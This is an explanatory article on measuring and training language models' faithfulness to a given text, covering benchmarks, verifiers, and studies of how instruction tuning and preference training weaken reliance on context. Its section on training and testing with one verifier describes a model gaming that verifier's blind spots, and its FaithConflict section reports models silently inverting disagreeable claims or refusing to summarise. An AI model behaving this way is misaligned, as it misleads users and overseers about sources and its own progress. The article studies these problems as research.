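# Fine-tuning language models to stay faithful to a given text

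## What faithfulness to a text means and how it is measured

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, which enables it to answer questions, summarise and rewrite. Many of its uses involve a document. A lawyer pastes in a contract and asks for the notice period, or a search product fetches a few web pages and has the model write an answer from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model should work from the document, but it often adds claims that are not there, or answers from what it learned in training even when the document differs. Careful prompting reduces this somewhat. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, aims to make the model keep to the text without a reminder. It is easier to show a gain on data like the training data than to show that the gain carries over to other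 tasks, domains, languages and kinds of conflict. Any finding about whether it carries over depends on how the study defines keeping to the text, and on who or what judges it.

### One passage, three answers

Suppose a model receives a question along with this passage: "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1968. Neil Armstrong commanded the mission, and Michael Collins stayed in orbit." The landing was actually in 1969. The text that the model receives with the question is called the *context*. The model's *parametric knowledge* (after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts) is what it can state from training alone. For almost any current model, this includes the correct year of the landing.

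Suppose a passage correctly names Neil Armstrong as the commander of Apollo 11 but dates the mission to 1968 instead of 1969. If a user asks who commanded the mission and the model answers Neil Armstrong, the answer is both faithful to the passage and true. If the user asks for the year, the answer 1968 is faithful even though it is false. The answer 1969 is true, but the passage doesn't support it.

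*Faithfulness* means that the context supports every claim in the output, even if the context is wrong. *Factuality* means that the output is true of the world, whether or not the context supports it. An *unsupported claim* is one that the context contradicts, like 1969, or does not contain, like the correct remark that Buzz Aldrin also walked on the Moon. A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the context and the model's parametric knowledge give different answers, as they do for the year. Researchers often put such errors in the context on purpose, creating a *counterfactual context*, because with a correct passage nobody can tell from the answer "1969" whether the model read it or remembered it.

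*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar line between "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination", though its second category is wider and includes ignored instructions and self-contradiction. It also reports an older distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which go beyond it. The survey defines the extrinsic kind in one place as output that cannot be verified from the source, and in another as output that cannot be verified from either the source or outside knowledge. The remark about Aldrin fits only the first definition, so the "hallucination rates" in two papers may measure different things. "Faithfulness" can also refer to a separate question, whether a model's stated reasoning reflects the computation that produced its answer.

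### Matching strings on counterfactual questions

A planted error makes faithfulness easy to score, because a program can search the output for the planted answer. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, used this method in their benchmark ConFiQA. They collected facts about much-visited Wikipedia subjects, which the models under test would very probably know, and had GPT-4 write a passage around each fact. They then replaced the key name throughout the passage with another of the same type. ConFiQA has three parts of 6,000 questions each. Questions in the first part depend on a single fact, which has been changed. The other two parts require a chain of two to four facts, of which one is false in the second part and all are false in the third. One question in the last part is who heads the state of which the footballer Bobby Moore is a citizen. In the passage, Moore is American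 and the US president is Željko Komšić, in reality a Bosnian politician. The faithful answer is therefore Komšić, and Bi and colleagues call a model's answer stubborn if it gives Charles III instead.

For Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta, 61.5% of the responses to single-fact questions contained the planted answer and 25.6% the original one. The original answer's share of the two, 25.6 / (61.5 + 25.6) or 29.4%, measures how often the model keeps its original answer instead of adopting the planted one. Exact match, which counts only responses that consist of the planted answer and nothing else, was 0.5%. With a prompt that presented the passage as somebody's opinion and told the model to follow it, the share with the planted answer rose to 77.3% and exact match to 54.7%. Exact match evidently depends on the form of the answer at least as much as on its faithfulness.

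Bi and colleagues do not credit a response that negates the planted answer or also contains the original one. A model that gives the passage's answer but adds that the passage seems to be mistaken therefore fails, although many users would want that response. GPT-4o gave the planted answer in only 12.1% of single-fact cases, and Bi and colleagues take results like this one as a sign that more advanced models rely more on their own knowledge. But some of the responses counted as failures may have given the planted answer with a warning to the user, and the frequencies do not distinguish these from responses that relied on the model's own knowledge.

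NQ-Swap uses the same logic but less invented material. Its questions come from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with Wikipedia passages. Each passage has a substitute in place of the true answer, following a procedure that Longpre and colleagues published in 2021 and Bi and colleagues reuse. A model succeeds if it answers with the substitute.

FaithEval covers more ways in which a context can be defective. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a safety test suite that includes it, FaithEval has 4,992 question–context pairs of three types. The model should *abstain* if the context lacks the answer, for instance by replying "unknown", report a conflict instead of choosing one answer if the context is inconsistent, and follow the context if it is counterfactual. A model that had learned to repeat whatever name the passage gives would do well on the counterfactual items and badly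 on the unanswerable ones, and an average over all three types would hide this. Paired tests of answering and abstaining exist for that reason.

### Entailment models and claim verifiers

String matching works only when there is one short correct answer. A summary or a page of advice doesn't have one, so a person or a model has to check each claim against the context.

An entailment model classifies whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In principle, its output can serve as a faithfulness score when it is used to check a claim against the document. But the standard training sets for entailment contain simpler examples than this task involves. A single sentence written by a language model may contain four separate facts, each of which may depend on two or three sentences of the document.

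In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) built a small *verifier*, a model that judges whether a text supports a claim. It labels a sentence as supported or unsupported by a document; if there are several documents, support from one is enough. They generated training data in two ways. In the first, GPT-3.5 split a human-written claim into its smallest facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when read together, and then a document containing all of these sentences. Leaving one sentence out produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. The second procedure started with human-written documents, deleted sentences one at a time and checked which claims the remaining text still supported. Together, the two procedures produced 14,000 examples, to which Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from an existing entailment set.

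The MiniCheck paper tested its verifier on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets in which people had labelled claims as supported or not. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims passed and the share of unsupported claims caught. Guessing scores 50. The best MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, scored 74.7 against 75.3 for GPT-4, at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. The same base model trained on entailment data alone scored 61.4. This 13-point difference from training data was larger than most differences between the models in the comparison. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a cheap verifier, but it also means that the verdicts depend heavily on the training data.

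### From claims to a score

The judgments on individual claims still have to be combined into a score. Suppose a model summarises the Apollo passage in four claims: the landing took place in July 1968, Armstrong commanded, Collins stayed in orbit, and Aldrin walked on the surface. The passage supports three of them. The answer scores 75% if we count the share of supported claims, but 0 if we score the response as a whole and count any unsupported claim as a failure.

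Length also affects the two scales differently. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer of five claims has a 77% chance of being fully supported, and an answer of twenty claims has only a 36% chance. A model that only learned to write shorter answers would therefore score higher on the response scale without improving on the claim scale.

### A language model as judge

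FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind and Google Research, uses the stricter count. It has 1,719 requests written by people, about half of them public, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an instruction to use only that document. The judges are general language models prompted with a description of the task, and they pass a response only if the document supports everything in it that needs support. To guard against evasion, they also disqualify responses that don't address the request. For example, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to a financial report but useless to somebody who wanted the reasons. Disqualification took between 1% and 5% off the models' scores.

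*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checked its judge models against human labels on 402 responses, about 13% of which were not grounded in the document. With the best of seven prompts for each judge, GPT-4o wrongly accepted 32% of the ungrounded responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 56%. With its worst prompt, GPT-4o accepted 98% of them but still agreed with the human labels 84% of the time, because most responses were grounded. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when errors are rare. Judges also rated their own model's responses higher, by 3.23% on average, so the benchmark averages the scores of three judges.

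Newer judges have not solved the problem. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Tao, Das, Haas, Goldshtein et al., 2025) describes a second version of the benchmark, which keeps the same requests and uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. On a new set of 320 labelled responses, both judges reached a macro-F1 of about 65 out of 100. Macro-F1 averages the scores for recognising grounded and ungrounded responses, and for ungrounded responses alone the judges scored 46 and 50.

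### People marking spans

Human reading is the standard for all of these instruments. The largest set of human annotations used in studies of faithfulness training is RAGTruth, for which Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) hired annotators with degrees in English, communications or related fields to mark the exact words in a response that the context does not support. The corpus contains 17,790 responses by six models in three tasks: answering everyday questions from retrieved passages, summarising news, and describing a business from a structured record. In one example, the passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30. The model wrote that the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks, and the annotators marked that phrase. A response fails if it contains any marked words, as 43% of all responses and 69% of the business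 descriptions did.

Niu and colleagues sort the marked spans into conflicts with the context and baseless additions, and label each as evident or subtle. They count true facts that the context doesn't mention as errors because, they argue, models often get such details wrong and RAG products usually forbid them. They flag these spans so that others can exclude them. Two annotators read each response, and a third reviewed the larger disagreements. The two agreed on whether a response contained an unsupported claim for 91.8% of responses, and on where such claims began and ended for 78.8% of spans.

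### How often verifiers err

A balanced accuracy of 75 means that about one verdict in four is wrong when supported and unsupported claims are weighted equally. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five verifiers on the LLM-AggreFact data. Two of them, GPT-4-turbo and a seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck model, had average scores about one point apart but often flagged different claims. On 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one of the two were flagged by both. On a set of expert questions, GPT-4-turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while the MiniCheck model's rates were nearly the reverse. Small errors also grow when verdicts on claims are combined into a score for a whole response. For summaries of media interviews, GPT-4-turbo underestimated one system's error rate by 12.9 points when counted by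 claim, and the largest such gap when counted by response was 29.8 points.

Verifiers do better at comparing systems. The same two verifiers were wrong on 20% to 26% of the pairs, either showing a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missing one that the labels showed. None of the five verifiers reversed a significant difference. A large gain in a verifier's score therefore probably reflects a real gain in faithfulness, unless the system was trained to score well on that verifier.

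All five verifiers relied on shared wording. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that repeated most of the document's phrasing, and they tended to reject supported claims written in very different words. Verifiers that split a long document into pieces also wrongly rejected claims that combine facts from distant parts of it. Cutting off the end of a long document is worse than splitting it. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on documents of about 17,500 tokens, with errors planted in half of the responses. A detector that could read only 8,000 tokens found 6% of the unsupported material, while one that could read the whole document found 55%.

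A detector's accuracy also depends on the mix of examples in its training data. Liu and colleagues tried adding question-answering sets in which 89% to 100% of the answers contained errors, compared with 43% in RAGTruth. This made the detector worse, because it learned to expect errors and reported too many. The MiniCheck model's training examples seldom require long chains of inference, and it does poorly on claims that do. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that MiniCheck had a macro-F1 of 59.3 on a benchmark of complex claims, while OpenAI's o1, with a few worked examples in its prompt, reached 75.1. Adding 25,200 synthetic multi-step examples to the training set of a comparable model raised its score on those claims from 58.5 to 66.0.

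When a verifier disagrees with a human label, the label is sometimes wrong. Seo and colleagues rechecked a sample of 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks and found 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. They warn against applying these rates to the full datasets, because they had filtered the sample and closely read only the fifth that looked suspicious. The corrections moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth among nine models, behind larger models it had seemed to beat.

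### Training and testing with the same verifier

Fine-tuning for faithfulness takes three main forms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of target answers, which here are answers that the context supports. Preference training uses *preference pairs*, each made up of a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and moves the model towards the chosen one. The answers "Komšić" and "Charles III" to the question about Bobby Moore make such a pair, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one way of learning from it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. A verifier can filter the target answers for SFT, decide which answer in a preference pair is chosen, or supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

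Seo and colleagues note that verifiers are now used both to train models and to measure their faithfulness, and often the same verifier does both. An imperfect verifier understates progress if its error rates stay the same. In an invented example, a model writes 100 claims, of which 80 are supported, and the verifier passes 90% of the supported claims and 30% of the unsupported ones, giving a score of 72 + 6 = 78. If training raises the number of supported claims to 90 and the error rates don't change, the score becomes 81 + 3 = 84, so a true gain of ten points is measured as six.

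The verifier's error rates do not stay constant during training. Suppose the number of supported claims remains at 80, but the model drifts towards the sort of unsupported claim that this verifier misses, such as a sentence copied from the document with one detail altered, so that 60% of the unsupported claims now pass. The score is 72 + 12, which is again 84, the same as for a real improvement, although nothing has improved. Optimisation favours whatever the verifier rewards, including its mistakes, and only a measurement with different mistakes can distinguish the two cases. The studies of verifier error do not estimate how large this effect is in practice, but the blind spot for copied wording that Godbole and Jia found is the kind that training could exploit.

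Using a second verifier for the test helps to the extent that its errors differ from those of the verifier used in training, but their shared weakness for copied wording suggests that the errors may not differ much. Having people read a sample is better but more expensive. String matching on counterfactual questions needs no verifier, but a similar problem arises when the training pairs and test questions come from the same generation process, as they do in ConFiQA. A model may then learn patterns specific to that dataset, such as passages with exactly one kind of swapped name and questions that always have an answer in the text. An *out-of-distribution test* checks for this by using a task, domain, language or kind of conflict that was absent from the fine-tuning data.

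## Theory and checkpoint studies: how ordinary fine-tuning weakens reliance on the text

A model that developers want to make more faithful has usually already been through *instruction tuning*, which is SFT on a broad collection of requests and good responses to them. Several studies find that instruction tuning can make a model worse at using documents, even though many of the training requests include one, and that the preference training that follows can make it worse still.

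Part of the reason lies in the training objective. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, write it out for an instruction i, a context c and a reference response consisting of the tokens t₁, t₂ and so on. Training minimises the loss

L = −Σₖ log P(tₖ | i, c, t₁ … tₖ₋₁),

which means that it raises the probability of each token in the reference response, given the instruction, the context and the tokens before it. No term in the sum depends on whether the context supports the response.

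Suppose the reference summary of the Apollo 11 passage includes the remark about Buzz Aldrin walking on the Moon. If the model gives the name "Aldrin" a probability of 1%, the name adds 4.6 to the loss (treating it as one token). At 50% it adds only 0.7, so training rewards the model for making an unsupported claim. Aldrin is famous enough for the model to draw on its parametric knowledge. But if the reference summary of a news article gives a local councillor's age and the article doesn't, the model can only memorise the number or learn that summaries of this kind contain ages. If it learns that they contain ages, it may well supply one for the next councillor too.

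Removing such claims from the references doesn't fully solve the problem, because the loss is the same whether the model read a supported answer in the context or remembered it.

### Context reliance rises, then falls

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked the effect of this during training. They fine-tuned three open models (Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B) on three public instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca) for up to two passes through the data. They tested a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, every 50 steps.

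Two of the three tests use counterfactual contexts. One has biographies of 500 real people with details swapped, and the other has 400 questions about invented world events, such as an earthquake in 2030 after which Afghanistan moves its capital from Kabul to Herat. The third test has no document. The model must follow an instruction, for example to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of the familiar "fonder".

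As Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on TULU, its reliance on the context rose from about 30% to 60%, then dropped to around 35%. On the invented events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Goyal and colleagues call this pattern *context-parametric inversion*, and they found it across all three model families and all three instruction sets. Meanwhile, the average score on four standard benchmarks kept rising. These included SQuAD, a reading test in which the passage contains the answer, but SQuAD doesn't reveal the problem because its passages are true.

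Goyal and colleagues tested several simple explanations:

- Overfitting would set in late, after the model had seen the same examples repeatedly. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass.
- Ordinary forgetting would show up as a steady decline on tasks unrelated to the training data, whereas here reliance on the context first improved.
- The model might have memorised facts during tuning that contradict the test passages. They removed the 5% of Alpaca examples that mention countries or capitals and tested the model on passages with false capitals, such as Lyon for France. Reliance still rose and fell.
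- There might have been too few examples with a context. They kept only the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that have one, and the drop remained. It also appeared when they tuned the model on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word.

The drop also remained when the model was told at test time to answer only from the context, and when fine-tuning updated all of the model's parameters. Most of the experiments had instead trained only a small set of added parameters.

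### Examples that need the context and examples that do not

Whether an example needed its context did make a difference. Given a passage about Emmy's love of playing the violin, a model needs the passage to answer what instrument Emmy played. If the passage is about Einstein instead, the model can answer from memory. Goyal and colleagues call the first kind of example *context-critical*. An example can also stop needing its context partway through the answer, because during training the model predicts each token given the earlier tokens of the reference answer. If the task is to list the top scorers of a country named in the context, the first player's name reveals the country, and the model can fill in the rest from memory.

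To separate the two kinds, they measured how well the model could predict each target answer without the context, then discarded the 25% of examples it predicted best. When they trained on the remaining Alpaca examples, context reliance barely dropped, and on SQuAD it did not drop at all. Scores on the standard benchmarks were lower than with the full Alpaca set. The smaller dataset alone is unlikely to explain why context reliance barely dropped, because the context-only version of Alpaca was much smaller still and context reliance still dropped there.

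The theory has to explain why the other examples are harmful only later. Goyal and colleagues analyse a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with a single layer. Its input is a context, a subject and a relation, for example "Bangkok, Thailand, capital", and it has to produce the answer. Attention weights determine how much each of the three contributes to the score of a possible answer. In a context-critical example, only the context points to the right answer. In an example the model has already learned, the subject also points to the right answer, and more strongly than the context does.

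Invented numbers can show how the balance shifts. Suppose the model divides its attention between the context and the subject, and the right answer competes with nine others that each score 0. In the context-critical example, the context is worth 4 points to the right answer and the subject is worth 0. In the known example, the context is worth 2 and the subject 4. Each example pulls attention towards its more useful token. The strength of the pull is the difference between the two values times the probability the model still gives to wrong answers.

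With 20% of attention on the context, the model gives the right answer a probability of 20% in the context-critical example and 80% in the known one. The first example pulls attention towards the context with a strength of 4 × (1 − 0.2) = 3.2, and the second pulls it towards the subject with a strength of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4, so attention moves to the context. Once 95% of attention is on the context, the probabilities are 83% and 48% and the pulls are about 0.7 and 1.0, so attention moves back towards the subject. If the model is later given a passage that contradicts a fact it has memorized, it is more likely to answer from memory than it was when attention to the context peaked.

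In this example, if the training steps were very small, attention would settle at about 85% without overshooting. The theorem has a similar condition, since it proves a rise and then a fall over two training steps only for a suitable learning rate. It also assumes that only the attention weights change and that there are at least as many context-critical examples as known ones. This shows that the mechanism can produce the pattern, but a real model has dozens of layers. Goyal and colleagues did see attention to the context rise and fall while fine-tuning a Llama model on Alpaca, but they explicitly make no causal claim.

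Adding recall examples that have no context to the training data also strengthens the pull towards the subject. If training also changes the part of the model that stores facts, the model starts to memorise the answers to context-critical examples and can then answer them without the context. This suggests training only the parts that direct attention. Doing so improved reliance on the context for the invented events but not for the biographies or quotations, which only partly supports the theory. The theory also suggests adding counterfactual examples, but these helped only with conflicts similar to the added ones.

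### Losing track of the user's text

A model can also fail to use a context that contradicts nothing it knows. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, inserted a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park into a long, unrelated text and asked the model to retrieve it. They measured the share of keywords the model recovered, averaged over 400 combinations of text length and position. They compared eight open models, from 7 to 27 billion parameters, with their official instruction-tuned versions, and most made more errors after tuning.

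Instruction-tuned models normally receive a request inside a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's text ends and the response begins. When Wang and colleagues left the markers out, the tuned models did much better, and some beat their untuned versions. Llama-2-13B-chat, for example, recovered 92.1% of the keywords with the template and 95.8% without it. Since the parameters were identical in both tests, tuning must have taught the model to respond differently when the template is present, rather than erasing its ability to find the sentence.

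The habit is visible in the attention weights. In every model, the template reduced the attention that one selected part of the network gave to the user's text. But Llama 3 and Gemma 2 still found the sentence every time in texts of under 4,000 tokens, so less attention doesn't always mean failure. Increasing Llama-2-13B-chat's attention to the user's text raised its score from 92.1% to 93.8%, recovering about half of the loss. It also lowered the model's score on DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic, from 46.2 to 45.8.

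Like Goyal and colleagues, Wang and colleagues trace the problem to training examples that the model can answer without using the user's text. They found that a small tuned model attended heavily to that text while producing the response in only some examples: 10% of ShareGPT, 18% of UltraChat and 23% of WizardLM, three widely used instruction-tuning datasets. They added a special token to these examples during training, and to every request at test time, as a signal to use the text.

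This raised SQuAD scores by 0.2 to 2.9 points for all nine combinations of three models and three instruction sets. The largest gain was in the hidden-sentence test, where Llama 2 7B trained on ShareGPT went from 34% to 70%. GPT-4's rating of the same model's general responses fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10, and this rating fell in three of the nine combinations. Wang and colleagues warn that the token may also become associated with other features of the marked examples, such as their style.

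### Tuning with and without a context

Comparing a model tuned with contexts to one tuned without them can help test whether examples without a useful context are the problem. Lee and colleagues made this comparison with three base models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and a set of 29,000 instructions. They tuned one version of each model with relevant passages placed before the sentences of the response, and the other with only the instruction as context. They computed the loss on the response but not on the passages.

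On eleven datasets that supply a context, the models tuned with passages scored 5.5 points higher on average, although they did worse in 5 of the 33 comparisons. They gained the most, 12 to 21 points, on questions with counterfactual passages. When answering ordinary search questions, the model tuned with passages attended most to the context for 60.6% of the tokens it produced, compared with 23.6% for the other model, which attended mostly to its own previous words.

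Both versions were fine-tuned, so these scores don't show how much of the difference came from the passages helping and how much from their absence doing harm. The scores are also compatible with the drop that Goyal and colleagues found in context-only data. Lee and colleagues trained for three epochs, and a model's performance can peak and decline during training but still end higher than the other model's.

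However, the model tuned with passages did worse on knowledge questions when the test supplied no context. The two versions scored about the same on seven benchmarks of general language understanding, averaging 68.4 and 68.2, but those benchmarks don't measure how well a model follows open-ended instructions. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) measured this in Vicuna-7B, a model already tuned for chat. Further training on tasks that depend on a context made the model more faithful but cut its instruction-following score by 37.9%. The score still fell considerably among responses of similar length, so shorter answers don't fully explain the drop.

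Tuning without a context can also cause a related kind of false statement. If a target answer contains a fact that is new to the model, the loss rewards the model for asserting something it has no basis for, and this habit may carry over to other questions. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test by training models on answers that contradict what they know, with and without a passage that supports the false answer. Models trained with the passage could get the answer by reading, and they memorised fewer of the false answers and kept more of their original knowledge than models trained without it. The experiment concerns the factuality of answers given without a context, and it used contradictory facts, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of training on unfamiliar but true facts.

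### Documents that the model disagrees with

After instruction tuning, developers often use preference training on general requests to make responses more helpful and less harmful. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how faithfulness changes across these stages. Their dataset, FaithConflict, contains 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which averages 264 words and presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study. One document presents a claim the model should agree with, such as that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other presents a conflicting claim, in this case that they should sleep on their stomachs.

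The model has to summarise each document in one sentence. The gap between the two versions is the share of summaries that are faithful when the model agrees with the document, minus the share when it disagrees. Both versions have the same length, style and structure, so these can't explain a gap. But the two claims can differ in more than their truth. In one pair, the true claim is that people of all religions vary widely, and the false one is that Muslims are criminal and dangerous, which is also offensive. A language model judged whether each summary was faithful, and on a sample of 100 it always agreed with the majority of five human annotators.

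For two open model families, Tulu-3 and OLMo-3, the developers have published checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The gaps that Zahraei and colleagues measured, in percentage points, were:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
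| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Almost all of the drop in Tulu-3 70B's faithfulness came from documents it disagreed with. The share of faithful summaries for these documents fell from 92.9% after SFT to 65.5% after DPO, while for other documents it stayed at about 97%. Among summaries of the documents it disagreed with, the share that stated the opposite of the claim without any sign that the model had altered it rose from 2.8% to 23.9%. For harmful or prejudiced claims and scientific misinformation, that share rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

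All 22 checkpoints in the study had a gap, ranging from 3.8 points to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap averaged 30.7 points for harmful claims and misinformation and 16.8 for false statements in mathematics and general knowledge, and was close to zero for contested political, moral and scientific questions. This pattern is consistent with the text conflicting with something firmly established in the model, and makes a general weakness at summarising unlikely.

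### From a stage of training to a cause

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the rise from 4.2 to 31.2 occurred because the preference pairs penalize the two kinds of mistake unequally, though the measurement alone does not establish this. In their account, a faithful summary of an objectionable source tends to be the rejected answer because it spreads a harmful claim, while an unfaithful summary is penalized little, and the model then applies this lesson more widely.

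Zahraei and colleagues tested this account and found limited support for it. They scored FaithConflict responses with the Tulu-3 reward model, which predicts which of two responses people would prefer. It scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of the pairs on contested questions and in 78.6% of those on harmful claims. The training signal was therefore weaker on harmful claims, where the models were least faithful, but it still favoured faithfulness in most pairs. Zahraei and colleagues accept that the simple version of their account is wrong. A second way of pairing the responses gave a conflicting result.

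Comparing released checkpoints can show at which stage a behaviour changed, but not which part of that stage was responsible, because the prompts, the responses and the loss all change between SFT and DPO. Training on the same preferences with a different algorithm might have produced the same gap. Testing this would require training models with several algorithms on identical data, which Zahraei and colleagues leave to future work.

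They ran the Tulu-3 recipe themselves on Llama 3.1 8B, once with all of the data and once without the safety examples. With all of the data, the gap was 9.7 points after SFT and 21.8 after DPO, so DPO added 12.1. Without the safety examples, it was 8.7 and 20.2, so DPO added 11.5. SFT therefore accounts for a little over 40% of the final gap, and DPO is the largest single contributor. This calculation attributes the whole gap after SFT to that stage, as if the untuned model had none.

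Removing the safety examples made the DPO model 7.5 points more faithful on harmful claims and misinformation, but slightly less faithful on mathematics and general knowledge. Most of the overall gap remained. Safety training therefore explains part of the problem in the area it covers, and the rest must have another cause, perhaps reliance on parametric knowledge.

In the most direct test of the proposed cause, Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the preference pairs so that faithful summaries of disagreeable sources were the chosen answers, then reran only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This is good evidence that the choice of pairs can control much of the gap, but weaker evidence that the original pairs created it, because new pairs could also reduce a gap that had another cause.

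### Whether a model should repeat a false claim

If a document claims that infants sleep best on their stomachs, many people would want a model to intervene rather than just repeat the claim, because a parent might read the summary and act on it. Zahraei and colleagues reply that reporting what a document claims is a different task from giving advice. They also count a summary as faithful if it reports the claim and adds a clearly separate disclaimer. Such a summary can alert the parent to the danger and still let a doctor who is screening studies for dangerous recommendations find this one. If the model silently changes "stomachs" to "backs", the doctor will miss the study.

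The reply is convincing for silent inversions, but the score also counts errors that a reader can see, such as refusing to summarise or writing that a study "claims" something when the document says that it "confirmed" it. The request for a single sentence also leaves little room for a disclaimer. Counting visible errors matters little for Tulu-3 70B, because silent inversions account for 21 of the 27 points by which its faithfulness on disagreeable documents fell during DPO. It matters a great deal for Claude Sonnet 4.6, since more than half of that model's failures on these documents were refusals.

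Instructing a model to be faithful can make its summaries less faithful, as happened with Gemma-3 12B. On claims involving social bias, many of its summaries had counted as faithful because they reported the claim and added a disclaimer. When instructed not to add any opinion or judgment, the model dropped the disclaimers, and its share of faithful summaries fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

The kind of document also affects the kind of error. Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, between 37% and 46% of the responses were unfaithful, mostly because they softened the claim. Of all 4,592 responses, including those in which the models reasoned first, only two were silent inversions. The claims in real posts are less forceful than those in the study's templates, so the high rate of inversions in FaithConflict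 may be specific to false claims presented as the firm conclusions of large studies.

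## Controlled experiments with supervised data

Developers can keep fine-tuning from rewarding unsupported claims by changing the reference answers or how much each word counts in the loss. Most of these methods come from summarisation research before 2025. Researchers often trained models on headlines, news introductions and hospital notes, whose writers knew things that the source text leaves out.

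In the basic experiment, researchers fine-tune several copies of the same model, each with a different dataset or loss. If nothing else differs, that change must account for any difference in the results. Many of the studies change two things at once, though, so it takes care to work out which one mattered.

### One invented date under three losses

Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, found a typical unsupported claim in a dataset of medical abstracts and expert-written summaries from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Some summaries include the phrase "The evidence is current to" followed by a date that isn't in the abstract. Models fine-tuned on this dataset learned to add the phrase with incorrect dates.

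Suppose a reference summary ends with "The evidence is current to May 2015", and treat the date as a single token. Let pₖ be the probability that the model gives to the k-th token of the reference. The ordinary training loss described earlier, called cross-entropy, is then

L = −Σₖ log pₖ.

A token-masked loss multiplies each term by mₖ, which is 0 for an unsupported token and 1 for any other, so the date has no effect on training:

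L = −Σₖ mₖ log pₖ.

An *unlikelihood* term adds a penalty that grows with the probability of the unsupported token. The weight of the penalty is α:

L = −Σₖ mₖ log pₖ − α Σₖ (1 − mₖ) log(1 − pₖ).

If the model gives each of the five ordinary words a probability of 90%, and α is 1, the losses for this sentence are:

| Probability of "May 2015" | Cross-entropy | Token-masked | With unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
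| 10% | 2.83 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 1.22 | 0.53 | 1.22 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.53 | 2.83 |

Training with cross-entropy makes the invented date more likely, because the loss is lowest when the model is confident of that date. The masked loss is the same in every row. The unlikelihood term makes the date less likely, and its effect is strongest when the model is most confident.

All three losses still train the model to write "The evidence is current to", because those five words count as good, and a date has to follow them. The unlikelihood term lowers only the probability of "May 2015". Most of the probability it removes goes to whatever was next most likely, probably another date. Deleting the whole sentence from the reference avoids this problem.

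### Ignoring the examples with the highest loss

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, looked for an easier way to identify the bad sentences to delete, using the model's loss. They read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a collection of news articles with their titles, and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text that the model sees. For example, one article begins by saying that Microsoft is unveiling a new operating system, and its headline adds that this happens on Thursday. A model cannot predict such a detail, so these headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others.

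*Loss truncation* uses this difference. The model first trains on every example, because early losses are a poor guide to quality and the model can learn grammar even from a bad headline. After that, the program keeps a record of recent losses and sets the loss to zero for any example whose loss is above a cutoff. Kang and Hashimoto ignored the 60% of examples with the highest losses, so they must have discarded many supported headlines too.

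Crowdworkers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. The truncated model scored 3.79, the ordinary model 3.51 with its best decoding method, and the human headlines 3.63. But at test time the truncated model generated many candidates, and the program picked one from the tenth with the lowest loss. The ordinary model did not use this selection step in the factuality test, so the scores don't show how much truncation contributed.

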